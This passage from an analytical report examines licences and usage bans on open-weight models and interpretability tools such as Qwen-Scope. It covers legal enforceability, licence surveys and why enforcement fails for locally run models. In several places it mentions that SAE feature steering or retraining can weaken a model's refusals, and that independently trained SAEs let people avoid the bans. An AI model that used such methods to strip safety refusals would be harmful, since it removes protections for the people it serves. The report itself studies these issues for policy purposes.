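Google DeepMind, by contrast, released Gemma Scope 2 under a permissive licence, with no ban in its card. According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), the team chose that licence to enable and accelerate research by others. However, Google's Prohibited Use Policy for Gemma applies to the Gemma 3 models that the tool works on.

Google restricted the model but not the tool. Alibaba restricted the tool, but Chae and colleagues found that it releases its popular Qwen models under permissive licences, usually Apache 2.0.

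Google's arrangement makes more sense as a way of limiting misuse. An SAE can't produce text without the model it was trained on, so a rule attached to the model applies to everyone who edits that model, whatever tool they use. Qwen-Scope's ban applies only to people who use its SAEs, and someone who weakens a Qwen model's refusals by retraining it may never see the ban.

Alibaba has a general Usage Policy for Qwen on its website. Chae and colleagues compared it with other major policies and found that it covers harm, illegal activity, deception, high-risk uses, abuse of the platform and the protection of minors. Its penalties include warnings and removal, which suit customers of an online service better than people running a model on their own computers. The model cards and licences that come with Qwen models don't mention the policy, so someone could read them all without learning that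 it exists.

Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the pirate-speech experiment, used a third arrangement when it released SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, presents the release as a way to speed up research and doesn't mention restrictions. Those are in the model cards, under which anyone who uses the SAE for the 70B model agrees to Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, and anyone who uses the one for the 8B model agrees to the Llama 3.1 licence.

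Goodfire applies the same terms to the tool as Meta applies to the model, so users have one set of rules to follow and Goodfire didn't have to write its own. Meta's community licences include an acceptable use policy, and users of the tool are therefore also bound by Meta's list of forbidden uses.

Goodfire also removed toxic features from both SAEs before release, and it invites safety researchers who need those features to request them by email. This is more than Alibaba did, but removing features with toxic labels can't prevent people from weakening refusals with ordinary features, as Korznikov and colleagues did using Goodfire's SAE for the 8B model.

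| Tool | Terms for the tool | Terms for the models it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope | Custom licence, with a ban in the card | Mostly permissive licences, with a separate policy on Alibaba's website |
| Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0, with no ban in the card | Google's terms and Prohibited Use Policy |
| Goodfire's SAEs | Meta's licence for the matching Llama model | Meta's licence, which includes an AUP |

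### What the most popular models come with

Alibaba's mixture of documents is not unusual. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, as of 11 January 2026.

| Document or content | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
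| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| AUP | 106 | 21.2% |

Almost every popular model has a card, but only about one in five comes with an acceptable use policy (AUP). Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with 223 models, followed by MIT with 63.

The figure for safety content is probably too high. To measure how much cards discuss safety, Chae and colleagues searched them for words linked to 12 kinds of risk, based on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most common categories were information security, which appeared in 288 cards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which appeared in 256.

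Some of the search terms are very loose. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards the chemical and nuclear category, so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count as discussing weapons of mass destruction. "Availability" counts towards information security, and "synthetic" towards obscene and abusive content. Qwen-Scope's card would count as discussing nuclear dangers because it bans interfering with "model capabilities". The 75.2% figure appears to come from the same search, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the share of cards that contain useful safety information.

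Even genuine safety sections were often vague. Chae and colleagues found that many include a warning that the model may produce harmful content but don't describe how the model was tested, what went wrong or under what conditions. A company choosing between two models couldn't use such a warning to decide which was safer. Many cards also don't disclose whether the model was trained on another model's output, so users can't tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

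The AUP count depends on whether Alibaba's Usage Policy is included. Chae and colleagues left it out because the Qwen cards and licences don't refer to it. The sample had 96 Qwen models (19.2%), so counting the policy would have raised the number of models with an AUP from 106 (21.2%) to 202 (about 40%). Leaving it out is reasonable if the purpose is to measure what users are told, but the 21.2% figure understates the share of models whose developers have published rules.

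Of the 106 models with an AUP, 89 had it in a custom licence, such as Meta's for Llama. The other 17 were Gemma models, for which Google has a separate policy. Some developers also use different terms for closely related models. DeepSeek attaches use restrictions to its main models but releases its distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's output) under the MIT licence. Users of a distilled model must also follow the licence of the model it was built from, which could be a Llama or Qwen model.

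A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words its card contained, so heavy use evidently doesn't lead developers to document their models better. Who wrote the card mattered more, with Meta's and Google's tending to have many such words and Qwen's few.

### The rise of licences that forbid uses

Traditional software licences rarely restrict what people do with a program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that discriminate between fields of activity. A licence that forbids using the software for surveillance, for example, can't qualify, even if its other terms are permissive.

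Some AI researchers wanted to share their work openly without allowing every use of it. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces their solution to a 2018 proposal for Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), the best-known family of behavioural-use licences. These licences let people use, change and share a model as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses.

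The idea became popular in 2022 with the releases of BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. BLOOM is a large multilingual language model from BigScience, an international research collaboration. Its licence forbids, among other things, using the model to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had a similar licence. Meta included use restrictions in its licence for Llama 2 in 2023.

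McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences. One wanted to share work openly but worried about how others would use it. Another had considered adapting an existing licence but lacked the legal expertise and resources. A robotics developer wanted to forbid the destruction of people and property, which ordinary software licences don't cover.

The researchers also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences had rules on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but their other restrictions varied more. McDuff and colleagues argued for standard clauses that developers could combine to suit their own projects.

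A follow-up study by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all the models had a licence. The table combines both studies' results.

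| Date | Models with behavioural-use licences | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

The 2025 number is an estimate from the published percentage. The 2025 study also used a broader definition that includes licences such as Llama's. The January 2024 figure leaves out 3,566 models under the Llama 2 licence, and adding them would bring it to about 45,000, or 26%.

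The number of models under licences with usage restrictions rose by about three-quarters after January 2024, but their share fell by half because models under other licences multiplied much faster. McDuff and colleagues describe their 2025 results as evidence of growing adoption, which is true only of the number of models.

The early growth may have depended heavily on Stable Diffusion. In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model with a behavioural-use licence, and people who adapt a model usually have to keep its restrictions. This inheritance could also explain the later decline in share. Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi are prominent families with open-source licences that have no behavioural-use clauses, so people who adapt them have no such restrictions to pass on.

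Counting models also gives heavy weight to ones that hardly anyone uses. When licences are ranked by downloads in January 2024 instead of by number of models, RAIL licences drop from second place to fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences. The survey by Chae and colleagues covers only popular models and found permissive licences on 61.4% of them, close to the 61.5% for open-source licences in the wider count. The match is partly a coincidence, because the survey's total includes models with no licence. Without those models, the permissive share would be about 72%.

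Some developers still want restrictions of their own. In March 2024, McDuff and colleagues launched a website where people can build a behavioural-use licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. In 14 months, users created more than 300 licences, and the most popular type allowed only research. Clauses on deception, malware and breaking the law were common, while those on death and bodily harm were rare. The researchers suggest this is because people find it harder to imagine a text generator causing physical injury.

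Licences with the same aim can differ in wording. BigScience's licence forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Meta's policy for Llama 2 and 3 also forbids threatening or bullying individuals or groups, or helping others to do so. Google's Gemma policy lists methods of harassment separately from the promotion of hatred. Anyone who combines models from several developers has to check each developer's wording.

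In 2026, the largest developers loosened some licences and tightened others. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, although earlier Gemma models came with Google's list of prohibited uses. Alibaba also used Apache 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, but not for the largest model in that series. The licence for that model has a $50 million threshold, a commercial restriction that affects high-earning businesses but does not stop a person at home from weakening the model's refusals.

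## Are these restrictions legally binding?

A developer can make a usage restriction binding in two main ways. One is a contract, in which the user agrees to follow the restriction. The other is a copyright license, which lets people copy a protected work on condition that they follow the restriction. Anyone who copies the work without permission infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to anything.

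Copyright can be enforced against people who never agreed to a contract. Suppose a university has a contract with Alibaba for Qwen-Scope, and a student passes the files to a friend. The friend isn't a party to the contract, but if Alibaba owns a copyright in the files, it can still object to the friend's copy. In the United States, the owner of a registered copyright can also sometimes collect damages set by statute without proving a loss, while a developer suing for breach of contract normally has to prove how much it lost. Because Alibaba gives Qwen-Scope away, it would struggle to show that it lost money when a hobbyist used the files to make a model write insults.

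Klyman treats AUPs as legally binding once a developer includes them in a licence or terms of service. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many open-weight licences with responsible-use restrictions are probably unenforceable under US law. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such a restriction, so they based this prediction on similar cases.

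### Has the user agreed to anything?

People can't agree to terms they had no reasonable chance to see. US courts usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user accepts by ticking a box or clicking "I agree". They are less likely to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which a website owner posts behind a link and treats as accepted by anyone who uses the site.

Chae and colleagues cite two appeals court decisions on this point. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the bookseller had linked to its terms on every page of its website. The court held that the terms did not bind a customer who had placed an order, because a link is not enough by itself, even near the buttons a customer has to click.

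The older case, *Specht v. Netscape* from 2002, is closer to Qwen-Scope because it involved free software. Netscape's users clicked a download button, and the reference to the licence terms was further down the page, visible only if they scrolled. The court held that they had not agreed to the terms. Netscape lost because the users had not clicked to accept any terms, so the case was not a ruling against clickwrap, although Chae and colleagues describe it as one.

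Courts can be strict about consent even when a company puts the terms in the sign-up process. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (February 2025), an appeals court held that a customer of a fitness-subscription company had not clearly agreed to the terms, even though she had gone through several sign-up screens that linked to them.

Qwen-Scope's ban would be hard to enforce under these decisions. The ban appears on Qwen's card for the Qwen3.5-27B set after the sample code and demo instructions, just before the citation. The card includes no request to accept the ban and no statement that using the files counts as acceptance. Alibaba Cloud's release announcement links to the download pages but mentions neither the licence nor the ban.

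However, the ban is more likely to bind people who have read it. A researcher who quotes it in a paper and then keeps using the tool can't claim to have missed it. Alibaba would still have to show that the researcher accepted the ban as a term of use, but it would have a better case than against someone who never saw it.

| How someone gets the tool | Is there likely to be a contract that includes the ban? |
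|---|---|
| Clicks "I agree" on terms that include the ban | Yes |
| Reads the ban on the card, then uses the files | Possibly |
| Downloads the files without seeing the ban | Probably not |
| Gets the files from a friend, without the card or licence | Almost certainly not |

The first row is hypothetical for Qwen-Scope, since the card has no such step.

Even a valid contract can be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims. Some courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law leaves people free to copy. Henderson and Lemley note that the outcome depends partly on which federal appeals court has jurisdiction.

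A rule against using an SAE to harass people should be easier to enforce on this point than a rule against copying the SAE, because harassment isn't copying. Henderson and Lemley expect responsible-use terms to be easier to enforce in general than terms that forbid building competing products, which may also conflict with competition law.

They don't expect other US laws to make the restrictions binding. One federal law bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and another bans unauthorised access to computers. Neither seems to fit Qwen-Scope well, since Alibaba invites the public to download the files and people run them on their own machines.

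### Does anyone own the weights?

A copyright licence lets people do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need permission, and the licence's conditions lose most of their legal force. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a dictionary, whose publisher can't control how readers use a word they learned there because it doesn't own the word.

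Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, mainly because US copyright law requires a human author. In guidance from 2023, the US Copyright Office compared writing a prompt for an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. If a person asks for a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the machine chooses the words and rhymes, so the person isn't the author. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where a developer chooses the data and method but an automated process sets the weights.

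In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. But the case was about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, not about model weights, and the court didn't decide how much human control would be enough.

The second reason is that copyright doesn't protect a procedure, a system or a method of operation. Weights are instructions for turning an input into an output, so a court might consider them purely functional.

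The best counterargument is that weights resemble object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs. US courts have protected object code since the 1980s, although it is functional and people can't easily read it. Weights are also long strings of numbers that people copy whole. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights have no human-written original.

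Feature editing complicates this reply, because someone who strengthens a chosen feature deliberately decides one aspect of how a model behaves. Henderson and Lemley mention Anthropic's research on features as an example of such fine control, but they point out that automated training still determines most of a model's behaviour.

A developer could also argue that the weights are a protected collection of its training data. US law protects a collection only if someone was creative in selecting or arranging its contents, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything available on the internet qualifies. Arguing that a model is a copy of a collection would also be awkward for developers that authors and publishers are suing, because those developers have told courts that their models rarely store copies of the works they were trained on.

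These doubts apply at least as strongly to Qwen-Scope. According to Alibaba Cloud's announcement, the team sampled half a billion tokens (words or word fragments) from the models' original training data. The team chose the size of the dictionary and the number of active features, and training determined the rest. An SAE's directions are also arguably measurements of patterns that already exist in another model, and US copyright doesn't cover discoveries. Alibaba probably has a copyright in the sample code and the text of the card, but people can steer a model without copying either.

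Two European courts have ruled on whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. Neither court decided whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

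*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that weights could also qualify for the European Union's database right because they are a collection of numbers that people can retrieve one by one. This right protects investment in a database even if making it took no creativity.

In a 2004 case about horse-racing data, the EU's highest court held that this right covers investment in collecting existing data, but not in creating new data. Training arguably creates the numbers in a model, so the right may not cover them. The right is also generally limited to people and companies based in the EU. It might help a French developer such as Mistral, but would be unlikely to help Alibaba's Chinese companies. The United States has no equivalent right.

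A Chinese court has protected a model without relying on copyright. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling in favour of the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, whose model turned users' faces into comic-style drawings. A competitor had used much the same model in its own app. The court treated the model's structure and parameters as a commercial interest protected by unfair competition law. Alibaba could perhaps use this ruling against a rival that copied Qwen-Scope into a product, but it would be less useful against a hobbyist who generated offensive text.

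### Is every licence term a condition?

Even if copyright protects Qwen-Scope, breaking a rule in its licence isn't necessarily infringement. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission the licence grants, and covenants, which are promises. Someone who breaks a condition may be copying without permission, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract, so the developer again has to prove that a contract existed.

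In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied free model-railway software without keeping the notices that the licence required. The court treated the requirement as a condition of the licence, so the software's author could sue for copyright infringement without proving a separate contract.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned programs that automatically played the game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms prohibited these programs, but the court held that players who used them had only breached a contract, not infringed copyright. To count as infringement, a breach had to be connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and the court found no such connection in cheating at a game.

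A ban on generating violent or discriminatory text looks more like Blizzard's rule than the railway licence, because generating such text involves no more copying of the SAE than generating any other text. Alibaba may have included automatic termination to avoid this problem. If a user's permission ends at the first violation, any copies of the files they make afterwards are unauthorized. This argument still works only if copyright protects the SAE and the ban is part of the licence.

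### When the licence allows what the policy forbids

A developer can weaken its own usage restrictions by releasing a model under a permissive licence. Suppose a company downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 and uses it to write deceptive advertisements. Alibaba's general Usage Policy forbids deception, but the company can point to the licence, which has no such rule.

The text of Apache 2.0 favours the company. Under section 2, every contributor grants each recipient a permanent and irrevocable right to copy, adapt and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for passing it on, such as including the licence, marking changed files and keeping certain notices. Neither section restricts what people use the work for.

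Chae and colleagues argue that these sections leave no room for limits on use. They also cite section 9 to show that users don't have to accept the licence, but that section covers people who redistribute the work and choose to offer a warranty or accept extra liability. The rule they describe is in section 9 of the GNU General Public License, version 3. Their broader point still holds, because Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to click or sign to receive its permissions.

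The claim that the licence overrides an acceptable use policy (AUP) may go slightly too far, because Apache 2.0 doesn't prevent two parties from making a separate agreement. If a customer signs up for Alibaba's online service and accepts a policy that also covers downloaded models, the customer might be bound by both that policy and the licence. But Alibaba would have to prove the separate agreement, and anyone who wanted to avoid it could get the same model from someone else under Apache 2.0 alone.

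Section 4 also lets people attach different terms to their own modifications. A company that retrains a Qwen model to stop it from switching into Chinese could forbid some uses of its changes, but it couldn't withdraw the public's rights to the original model.

It is hard to work out which terms apply to Qwen-Scope. Alibaba didn't give the tool a standard permissive licence, so the conflict isn't quite the same.

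### Which licence covers Qwen-Scope?

A May 2026 copy of one *Qwen-Scope* card lists a custom licence named "qwen" and links to a licence file in that set's own repository. Alibaba has used that name for at least two agreements, the older Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement and the Qwen License Agreement of September 2024. The file could contain either of these or a text written for the tool, so the card alone doesn't show which text applies or whether it includes the ban.

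The 2024 agreement could plausibly be the licence for Qwen-Scope, and it doesn't refer to rules in a model card. It allows Alibaba Cloud to terminate a user's rights for breaching "this Agreement", which it defines as its own terms and conditions. If this is the licence, a user could reasonably argue that the model card's ban is a separate statement and that violating it doesn't end their rights.

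The user could also quote the definition of "You", which covers people using the material "for any purpose and in any field of use". That phrase supports the user's argument but doesn't settle it, because it defines who is covered without granting a right.

Alibaba could reply that the agreement applies to anyone who uses or distributes the material, whether or not they click to accept. That gives it a better basis for claiming a contract than the card does, although a US court would still ask whether the user had reasonable notice. Alibaba could also point out that the agreement covers "software and algorithms, consisting of trained model weights", which is probably broad enough to include an SAE.

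Third, users must follow applicable laws and regulations. Someone who used the tool to produce illegal material would breach the agreement even if the ban itself were not binding. But much of what the ban covers is legal in many countries. A violent short story written in Canada might violate the ban without breaking any law that applies to its author.

The agreement also requires anyone who uses the material to improve an AI model and then distributes that model to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the model's documentation. If these terms apply to Qwen-Scope, a company that used it to retrain a chatbot and then published the model would have to include one of these labels, even if the ban didn't bind the company.

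It is also unclear whether Alibaba changed Qwen-Scope's terms after the release. A later copy of the Qwen3.5-27B model card has the same ban but shows no licence field. This is weak evidence of a change, because the card covers a different set and the site that copied it may have left out some of the original information.

The edit history of the licence file would be better evidence, and Hugging Face keeps a public one for every file. For example, the history for an earlier model, Qwen2.5-3B, shows that its licence file was created and then updated in September 2024 (Qwen, 2024). A user who saves a dated copy of the licence with the weights could later show which terms applied on the day of the download.

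A licence link may not lead to a licence file. On Qwen's page for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a user reported that the link led to a missing file. This mattered little because the model card named Apache 2.0, and anyone can look up its text. If the file for a custom licence went missing, users would have no standard text to consult. The user's report doesn't show that Qwen-Scope has this problem.

### How Chinese law treats a vague rule

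If the 2024 agreement applies, Chinese law governs it. The agreement and the ban would probably count as standard terms, which one side writes in advance for repeated use and doesn't negotiate. China's Civil Code gives the other side special protections.

Article 496 requires the drafter to take reasonable steps to draw attention to terms that seriously affect the other person's interests, and to explain them on request. If the drafter fails and the other person doesn't notice or understand a term as a result, that person can argue that the term isn't part of the contract. A 2023 interpretation by China's highest court adds that a tick box or pop-up window alone does not prove that the drafter met this duty online.

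Alibaba could argue that the heading "Caution" draws attention to the ban. A user could reply that the section is near the bottom of a technical page and that the announcement doesn't mention the ban. Alibaba may have to do more under Chinese law than under US law, since even an "I agree" button might not be enough under Chinese law.

Under Article 497, a standard term is void if it unreasonably increases the other side's liability or restricts that side's main rights. Alibaba's statement that violators bear all legal liabilities could be open to challenge if the company tried to use it to avoid responsibility for its own wrongdoing. It would be easier to defend if it meant only that users are responsible for what they do with the tool.

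Under Article 498, a court starts with the ordinary meaning of a standard term. If two or more reasonable interpretations remain, it must choose the one less favourable to the drafter.

The phrase "interfere with model capabilities" could mean damaging a model or making any deliberate change to it. Under this rule, a court that found both readings reasonable would have to choose the narrower one. A company could then use Qwen-Scope to stop its chatbot from lapsing into Chinese, at least under this part of the ban.

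For the same reason, Alibaba's claim to the right of final interpretation is weak. The clause would let Alibaba settle an ambiguity in its own favour, the opposite of what Article 498 requires. Measures from China's market regulator, in force since July 2023, also forbid standard consumer terms that give the business the sole or final right of interpretation.

Those measures don't clearly cover everyone who downloads Qwen-Scope. A university or a bank isn't a consumer, and it's debatable whether a hobbyist who gets a free research tool is one. But the Civil Code's rule on ambiguity also applies to non-consumers, so Alibaba's interpretation wouldn't automatically prevail against a company.

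### What termination can do

When a developer terminates a licence for downloaded files, only what the user is legally allowed to do with them changes. The files keep working, whereas a user whose website account is closed can no longer reach the service.

The card makes termination automatic, so a user would lose permission at the moment of the violation, even if Alibaba never found out. If the rule is vague, both sides might be unaware of the violation. A hobbyist could give a model a classical Chinese style, assume this was allowed, and keep using the model for years. If a court later adopted the broad reading, the hobbyist would have had no valid permission during that time.

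Terminating one user's rights is unlikely to affect other people who already have copies. The 2024 agreement requires anyone who shares the material to include the agreement, and each recipient accepts it by using the material. This most naturally means that each recipient has a separate agreement with Alibaba Cloud. If a laboratory shares Qwen-Scope with a company and later loses its own rights, the company should keep its rights as long as it follows the terms. The agreement doesn't state this directly, whereas version 3 of the GNU General Public License does.

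A recipient who gets only the weights, without the agreement or the card, probably has no contract that Alibaba could terminate, so Alibaba would have to rely on copyright or a similar right. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about model-generated text. A user may have promised not to train a competing model on the text, but once it's online, someone who made no such promise can download it.

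Termination may also have no effect on the results of an edit. SASFT, the Qwen team's training method for reducing stray Chinese in a model's output, uses an SAE only during training. Under the 2024 agreement, a company that lost its rights to Qwen-Scope would have to delete the SAE, but the retrained model wouldn't contain any part of it. Alibaba might argue that the model is a derivative work of the SAE, since the 2024 agreement makes a user's ownership of derivative works depend on compliance. This would be hard to argue if copyright doesn't protect the SAE.

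Alibaba could take Qwen-Scope offline or publish stricter terms, but a new licence generally wouldn't bind people who had accepted the old one. Unlike Apache 2.0, the 2024 agreement doesn't grant an explicitly irrevocable licence, but it provides for termination only after a breach or when a user sues over intellectual property.

A government can make licence termination more effective by giving it the force of law. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered AI providers to include a licence term preserving a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Because the licensee's duty comes from a statute, it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights. The Act doesn't cover harmful content, so it wouldn't help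 Alibaba enforce its ban on such content.

### Can a restricted release count as open source?

Alibaba Cloud calls Qwen-Scope an "open-source project", but a binding ban would conflict with the usual meaning of that term. Under the Open Source Definition, a licence may not restrict the fields in which a program is used, and the definition gives business and genetic research as examples.

The rule is meant to stop people from advertising software as open while keeping out users they don't like, especially businesses. It also saves users from comparing lists of forbidden uses whenever they combine programs. But it means an open-source licence can't prohibit even a use that almost everyone considers harmful. Supporters of the definition leave such prohibitions to criminal law and other legislation.

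A licence that includes Alibaba's ban doesn't meet the open-source definition, but a ban stated only in the card may not bind anyone. The 2024 agreement wouldn't meet the definition even without the ban, because it requires businesses with very large numbers of users to ask for a separate licence.

A model's licence can affect its developer's compliance costs in the European Union. The AI Act imposes documentation duties on developers of general-purpose AI models but exempts many free and open-source models from some of them. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, and a developer that qualifies must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

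In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, limits the number of users or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. The Commission is more flexible than the Open Source Initiative about safety. It allows developers to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are narrow, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

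These guidelines would probably allow a clause against using a model to attack hospitals' computers. Qwen-Scope's ban would be harder to justify as a safety term, because it covers all violent content and anything contrary to "socialist core values", and because part of it exempts scientific research.

The exemption probably doesn't matter for Qwen-Scope, since an SAE can't perform a wide range of tasks and is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. It matters more for the models Alibaba releases. Apache 2.0 meets the Commission's licence requirements, but the custom licence for the largest Qwen3.8 model probably doesn't. According to eWeek, businesses that offer that model as a service or run certain AI work assistants need a separate licence once their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12-month period. A developer that wants the exemption can keep a narrow safety rule in its licence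 but has to give up this kind of commercial restriction.

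## Do people obey the restrictions, and can a developer stop those who do not?

Even a restriction that a court would uphold needs someone to enforce it. Suppose an office worker uses Qwen-Scope to make a Qwen model more insulting, has it write abuse about a colleague, and posts the abuse under a false name. This would almost certainly violate Alibaba's ban on generating and spreading harmful information. To enforce the ban, Alibaba would have to notice the abuse, identify the worker, prove that the worker used Qwen-Scope, and obtain a remedy such as a court order.

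A violation leads to a remedy only if all four steps succeed. If each step independently had a 50% chance of success, only one violation in 16 would lead to a remedy. For files on a private computer, 50% is optimistic for most of the steps.

### From noticing a violation to stopping it

A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can screen it for abuse. Klyman notes that developers can respond by limiting how many queries a user may send or by banning the account. They don't have to go to court first. A banned user can open another account, but the company can close that one too.

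The office worker's requests never leave the worker's computer, and developers can't monitor models that people run locally, as the American public radio station WYSU (2026) points out. Alibaba could find the abuse only after the worker posted it, and the text might contain nothing to connect it with Alibaba.

Some people leave the computers that run their models exposed to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for such computers over 293 days and found 175,000, with a core of 23,000 producing most of the activity. Most ran the same handful of models. But knowing which model a computer runs doesn't reveal what its owner asks it to write, and a scan like this misses every computer that isn't exposed.

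Download records do little to identify anyone. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, explains that Hugging Face publishes download totals for each repository but not for each user. A person who downloads a model to three computers adds three to the total. People can also avoid the original developer's login requirement by downloading a reposted copy. Even a full list of names would be of limited use to Alibaba, because most people on it would have downloaded the files for lawful reasons.

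Even if Alibaba identified the worker, perhaps with help from the social network, it would still have to show that the worker used Qwen-Scope. The worker could have written the insults by hand, asked another model for them, or steered the Qwen model with someone else's SAE. Alibaba would need the worker's own files or a confession to find out which.

Even a successful lawsuit might not stop the worker. A court could order the worker to delete Qwen-Scope, but a copy on a memory stick would still work.

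| Step | Model on the company's servers | Files on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the violation | The company can screen requests and replies | The company sees only what the user makes public |
| Identify the user | The company has account details | Public download counts contain no names |
| Prove what the user did | The company has its own records | The evidence is on the user's computer |
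| Obtain a remedy | The company can close the account | The company needs a court or a hosting site, and private copies keep working |

### Training a replacement

Someone who wants to avoid Alibaba's terms can also use an SAE that Alibaba did not make. Kroonen AI spent four hours on an independent SAE for Qwen3.5-9B, using only one consumer graphics card. The table compares this SAE with one of the two sets of SAEs that *Qwen-Scope* lists for the same model.

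| | Kroonen AI's SAE | Qwen-Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | 1 of 32 | All 32 |
| Features per layer | 16,384 | About 65,500 |
| Training text | About 50 million tokens | About 500 million tokens |
| What it reads | The output of one processing step inside a layer | The model's running state after each layer |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 | Custom licence, with a ban in the card |

Alibaba's set has 128 times as many features in total. At Kroonen AI's pace, training an SAE for each layer would take about 128 hours, a little over five days, and these SAEs would still have smaller dictionaries than Alibaba's.

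Quality is harder to compare because Kroonen AI doesn't report how well the model works with the SAE's reconstructions or how well the features steer it. It does report that all 16,384 features became active during training. The SAE covers a layer halfway through the model, but in the Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues studied, the features that influenced the output most were in the last third. So four hours of work produces a usable research tool, but not one that matches Qwen-Scope. Few people seem to want it, as Kroonen AI's page showed nine downloads in the previous month.

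*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a more ambitious set of replacement SAEs. They are for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3, whereas Alibaba used the base versions for that series. The researchers trained them on public text, so others can repeat the work. The SAEs also cover two kinds of processing step that Qwen-Scope leaves out. They may be the better tools for studying how a finished Qwen3 chatbot behaves.

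People could also train SAEs for Qwen models before Alibaba released Qwen-Scope. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (January 2026) describes SAEs for two small Qwen3 models that Qwen-Scope does not cover. The researchers trained them using a public dataset and a public software library, mostly on the library's default settings.

Replacing Alibaba's SAEs gets harder as models grow. A hobbyist with one graphics card can't easily train SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5-27B. But someone who wants to weaken a model's refusals can do it without any SAE. The people who need the full set are mostly researchers and developers, so they would lose the most if Alibaba withdrew it.

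### Do licence terms reach the next user?

Many people use a model through an application that someone else built, and may never see the model's licence. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often applications still include the model's licence terms. They started with about 9,000 popular models on Hugging Face and searched GitHub, the main website for sharing software, for programs that used them. They examined the code to confirm that each program ran the model, since some only mentioned it in a comment. Then they used a set of compatibility rules to compare each program's licence with the model's.

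Of 362,424 links between a model and an application, 128,568 (35.5%) broke licence terms. In 85% of those cases, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL licence or Meta's Llama licence, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of applications kept the terms of an AI-specific licence.

These numbers measure labels, and a missing label doesn't always mean someone has broken the terms. A developer might write a program that fetches a Llama model from Hugging Face when it starts, and release the program under the MIT licence. That licence covers the developer's own code, Meta's licence still covers the model, and the developer may never have claimed otherwise. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because, on their reading, AI-specific licences generally require an application to include the original terms. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility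 rules, which don't cover such licences well, the share of conflicts fell to 3.2%.

A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed licences from datasets through models to applications. AI-specific terms carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. That is ten times the earlier figure, but the later study included only models whose makers disclose their training data, so the difference isn't evidence that developers have become more careful.

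One example is StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. Its licence restricts harmful uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with an identifiable licence had dropped its licence label. All 314 may be harmless, but a person who builds on one of them has no sign that the restrictions exist, and courts are reluctant to hold people to terms they had no reasonable chance to see.

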